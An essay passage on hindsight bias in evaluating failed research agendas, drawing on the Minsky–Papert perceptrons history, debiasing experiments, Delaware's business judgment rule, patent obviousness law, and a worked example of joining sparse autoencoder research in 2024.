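After an agenda fails, people look for whoever warned against it, but a correct warning may have been luck. If 64 commentators each judged six new agendas by tossing a coin, on average one would get all six right. That person would seem to have foreseen the outcomes, despite using the same method as the other 63. The wrong guesses get little attention, because people rarely go back to read warnings against agendas that later succeeded.

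A reviewer should search for an agenda's critics before learning who was right, and collect everything each critic predicted. It also helps to look for critics of successful agendas. If every successful agenda had a distinguished opponent with a good argument, finding one for a failed agenda is very little evidence that the failure was foreseeable.

The best-known opponents in the history of AI are Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose book *Perceptrons* (1969) examined an early kind of neural network. A perceptron adds up weighted evidence from many small detectors, each covering part of a picture, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. Minsky and Papert proved that this design has severe limits. For instance, a perceptron can't determine whether a picture has an odd number of black dots unless one of its detectors covers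 every point. And if each detector can cover only a fixed number of points, however large the picture, a perceptron can't always determine whether a figure is all in one piece.

The proofs covered networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere, but they called this an intuitive judgement and said somebody should investigate it. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, and funding and talent went to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers to do useful things, and today's language models build on that work.

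A reviewer in 1975 could have called neural networks a misdirected agenda and cited a mathematical proof. That verdict looks absurd in 2026, and people now tend to blame Minsky and Papert, which may also be unfair. In 1969 nobody had a practical way to train networks with several layers, and computers were far too slow for the networks that later succeeded, so doubting them was defensible. A reviewer following the five steps would have recorded a proof about single-layer networks and, separately, a guess about networks with several layers, labelled as a guess.

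In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs of perceptrons' limits came to represent the failure of the whole neural network approach largely because symbolic AI had won the funding and authority. He also argued that people rewrote the history again after neural networks revived in the 1980s. Hindsight had therefore shaped the record twice, in opposite directions. Judging an agenda dropped in 2020 or 2025 today is like judging neural networks in 1975, before their revival, and some of today's verdicts may not last either.

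### Remedies from psychology

Psychologists' most popular method for reducing hindsight bias in people who already know the outcome is to make them consider the opposite. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and had to say what probability they would have given it beforehand. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason why each of the three might be correct.

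Listing many ways an event could have ended differently can increase hindsight bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), people were given Fischhoff's account of the war with the Gurkhas and listed either two or ten other ways the war could have ended. Those who had to list ten were more biased, apparently because they struggled and took the difficulty as a sign that no other ending was likely. Someone reviewing a failed agenda should therefore list only one or two ways it could have worked.

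Recording forecasts in advance is a stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on anybody's good intentions. *Predicting Experimental Results* points out that people don't usually record forecasts of experiments, so they rely on informal impressions of who tends to be right. A written record doesn't rely on memory, and it includes the forecasters who turned out wrong. Forecasts are easy to record for an experiment that ends in six months with a single number. They are harder to record for an agenda, because the forecasters have to agree in advance on what would count as success in five years, and the researchers may have good reasons to change their aims in the meantime.

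### What company law and patent law do about hindsight

Courts have rules for judging decisions that later went wrong. In American corporate law, the business judgment rule protects directors whose decisions lose money, as long as they used a rational process and considered the important information that was reasonably available. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied it in 2009, when Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors over huge losses from subprime mortgages. Quoting an earlier case, the court added that even a decision a judge later thinks "stupid" or "egregious" doesn't make directors liable if the process was sound. Chancellor Chandler thought the shareholders were really complaining about decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly", as quoted in Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009). He dismissed most of the case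 but let a claim over the departing chief executive's $68 million package go ahead.

Baron and Hershey's students rated a physician lower when the patient died. Chandler's rule prevents that by having a judge look at what the directors did to inform themselves, without estimating what the odds were. A reviewer applying the rule to research would check whether a team read the relevant literature, tried a simple alternative, and listened to its critics. Directors also breach a separate duty of oversight if they set up no system for reporting problems or knowingly ignore the problems reported. A research team would do the equivalent by choosing measurements that cannot show failure, or by seeing bad results and carrying on as before.

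The rule is deliberately lenient, and a research funder should be stricter. Delaware judges apply it because directors who feared losing their own savings would avoid sensible risks, and because judges know little about business. Nobody sues researchers for backing the wrong method, and a funder who wants to choose better next time needs to know whether the choice itself was bad, even if a careful committee made it.

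Patent examiners face the opposite problem, because they judge whether a success was foreseeable. In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) set the relevant time as just before the application's filing date. But the examiner has already read the application, and almost any combination of known parts looks obvious once somebody has shown that it works.

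One federal appeals court guarded against hindsight by requiring evidence. A patent examiner who called it obvious to combine two known devices had to point to something, usually a document, that would have led people to combine them. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a dispute about a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the US Supreme Court unanimously found that the appeals court had applied its test too rigidly. The justices agreed that hindsight distorts such judgements, and KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton* reproduces their warning to be cautious of arguments that rely on it. But they rejected fixed rules that, in a phrase quoted in *Nonobviousness in the Twenty-First Century*, "deny factfinders recourse to common sense".

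The appeals court's test is a good default for reviewing research because it requires anyone who says an agenda's failure was obvious to produce a document from before the decision that makes the point. The Supreme Court's objection also applies, because some things are so obvious that nobody writes them down. For example, no paper from 2023 had to say that a new detector should be compared with a linear probe. A reviewer who accepts common sense as evidence should ask whether researchers at the time applied it to their successful projects, since a rule they rarely followed wasn't common sense.

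Warning people about hindsight probably does little by itself. Under the patent office's manual, a reconstruction by hindsight is acceptable if it uses only what skilled people knew at the time and nothing that the examiner learned solely from the application. In Mondaq's *That Invention Is Not Obvious*, a practitioner who has worked on hundreds of applications complains that this plays down the problem. He has an interest in getting patents approved, but Fischhoff's experiments support his complaint.

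### Trying it on a decision from early 2024

Suppose a researcher with good general skills decides on 1 March 2024 to spend a year on sparse autoencoders.

The evidence available at that date was thin but favourable. In 2023, two groups had found recognisable features in small language models. One of them, Anthropic, had studied a one-layer model and wrote that October that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. That was a bold claim, and a reviewer can hold Anthropic to it. The well-known features in Claude 3 Sonnet weren't published until May 2024, and the practical tests in which simpler methods won also came too late to count.

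There was also dissent, although none of it was aimed at SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed that a neuron, or a direction across many neurons, can seem to represent one simple concept when it actually represents something more complicated. That now reads like a prediction of the problems with interpretability scores that Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026. But the file should also include the worry that SAEs wouldn't scale to large models. That worry was at least as natural in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI had answered it by the summer of 2024. In March 2024, a reader couldn't have known which concern to take more seriously.

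A reviewer could try using GPT-4.1 as a judge, since its training data ended in June 2024, before the first studies in which SAEs failed at a practical task. But that data would cover Claude 3 Sonnet, and without special training GPT-4.1 did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Human judges who know neural networks well and haven't heard what happened to SAEs would be better, if the reviewer could find any.

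A comparison needs an agenda from the same months that went well. *Have we already lost?* (2026) suggests one. In it, a member of the AI safety community recalls that the plan in mid-2024 included techniques for aligning and controlling current models, which the writer thinks have gone better than expected. The plan also included mechanistic interpretability, the branch that SAEs belong to, as work that was infeasible at the time but worth scoping out so that AI systems could do it later. If documents from 2024 describe the same plan, they would support a few people joining SAE research and count against a rush. The post alone can't settle this, because it was written two years later and one reader replied that the plan was one group's, not the whole field's.

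Based on this file, joining was a reasonable bet for one person, though a careful recruit might have started by comparing the agenda's method with a simple one. The decision looks different for a field, because sixty people can each make a sensible choice in the same spring without knowing about the others. The file contains little information about that wider decision.

Other gaps in the file are harder to fill. It doesn't include the odds that people had in mind or the doubts that people such as Marks expressed only in private documents. If somebody in 2023 had tried a linear probe, found that it matched an SAE and moved on without writing it up, there would be no trace of it, so a reviewer who finds no such comparison can't tell whether anybody made one.
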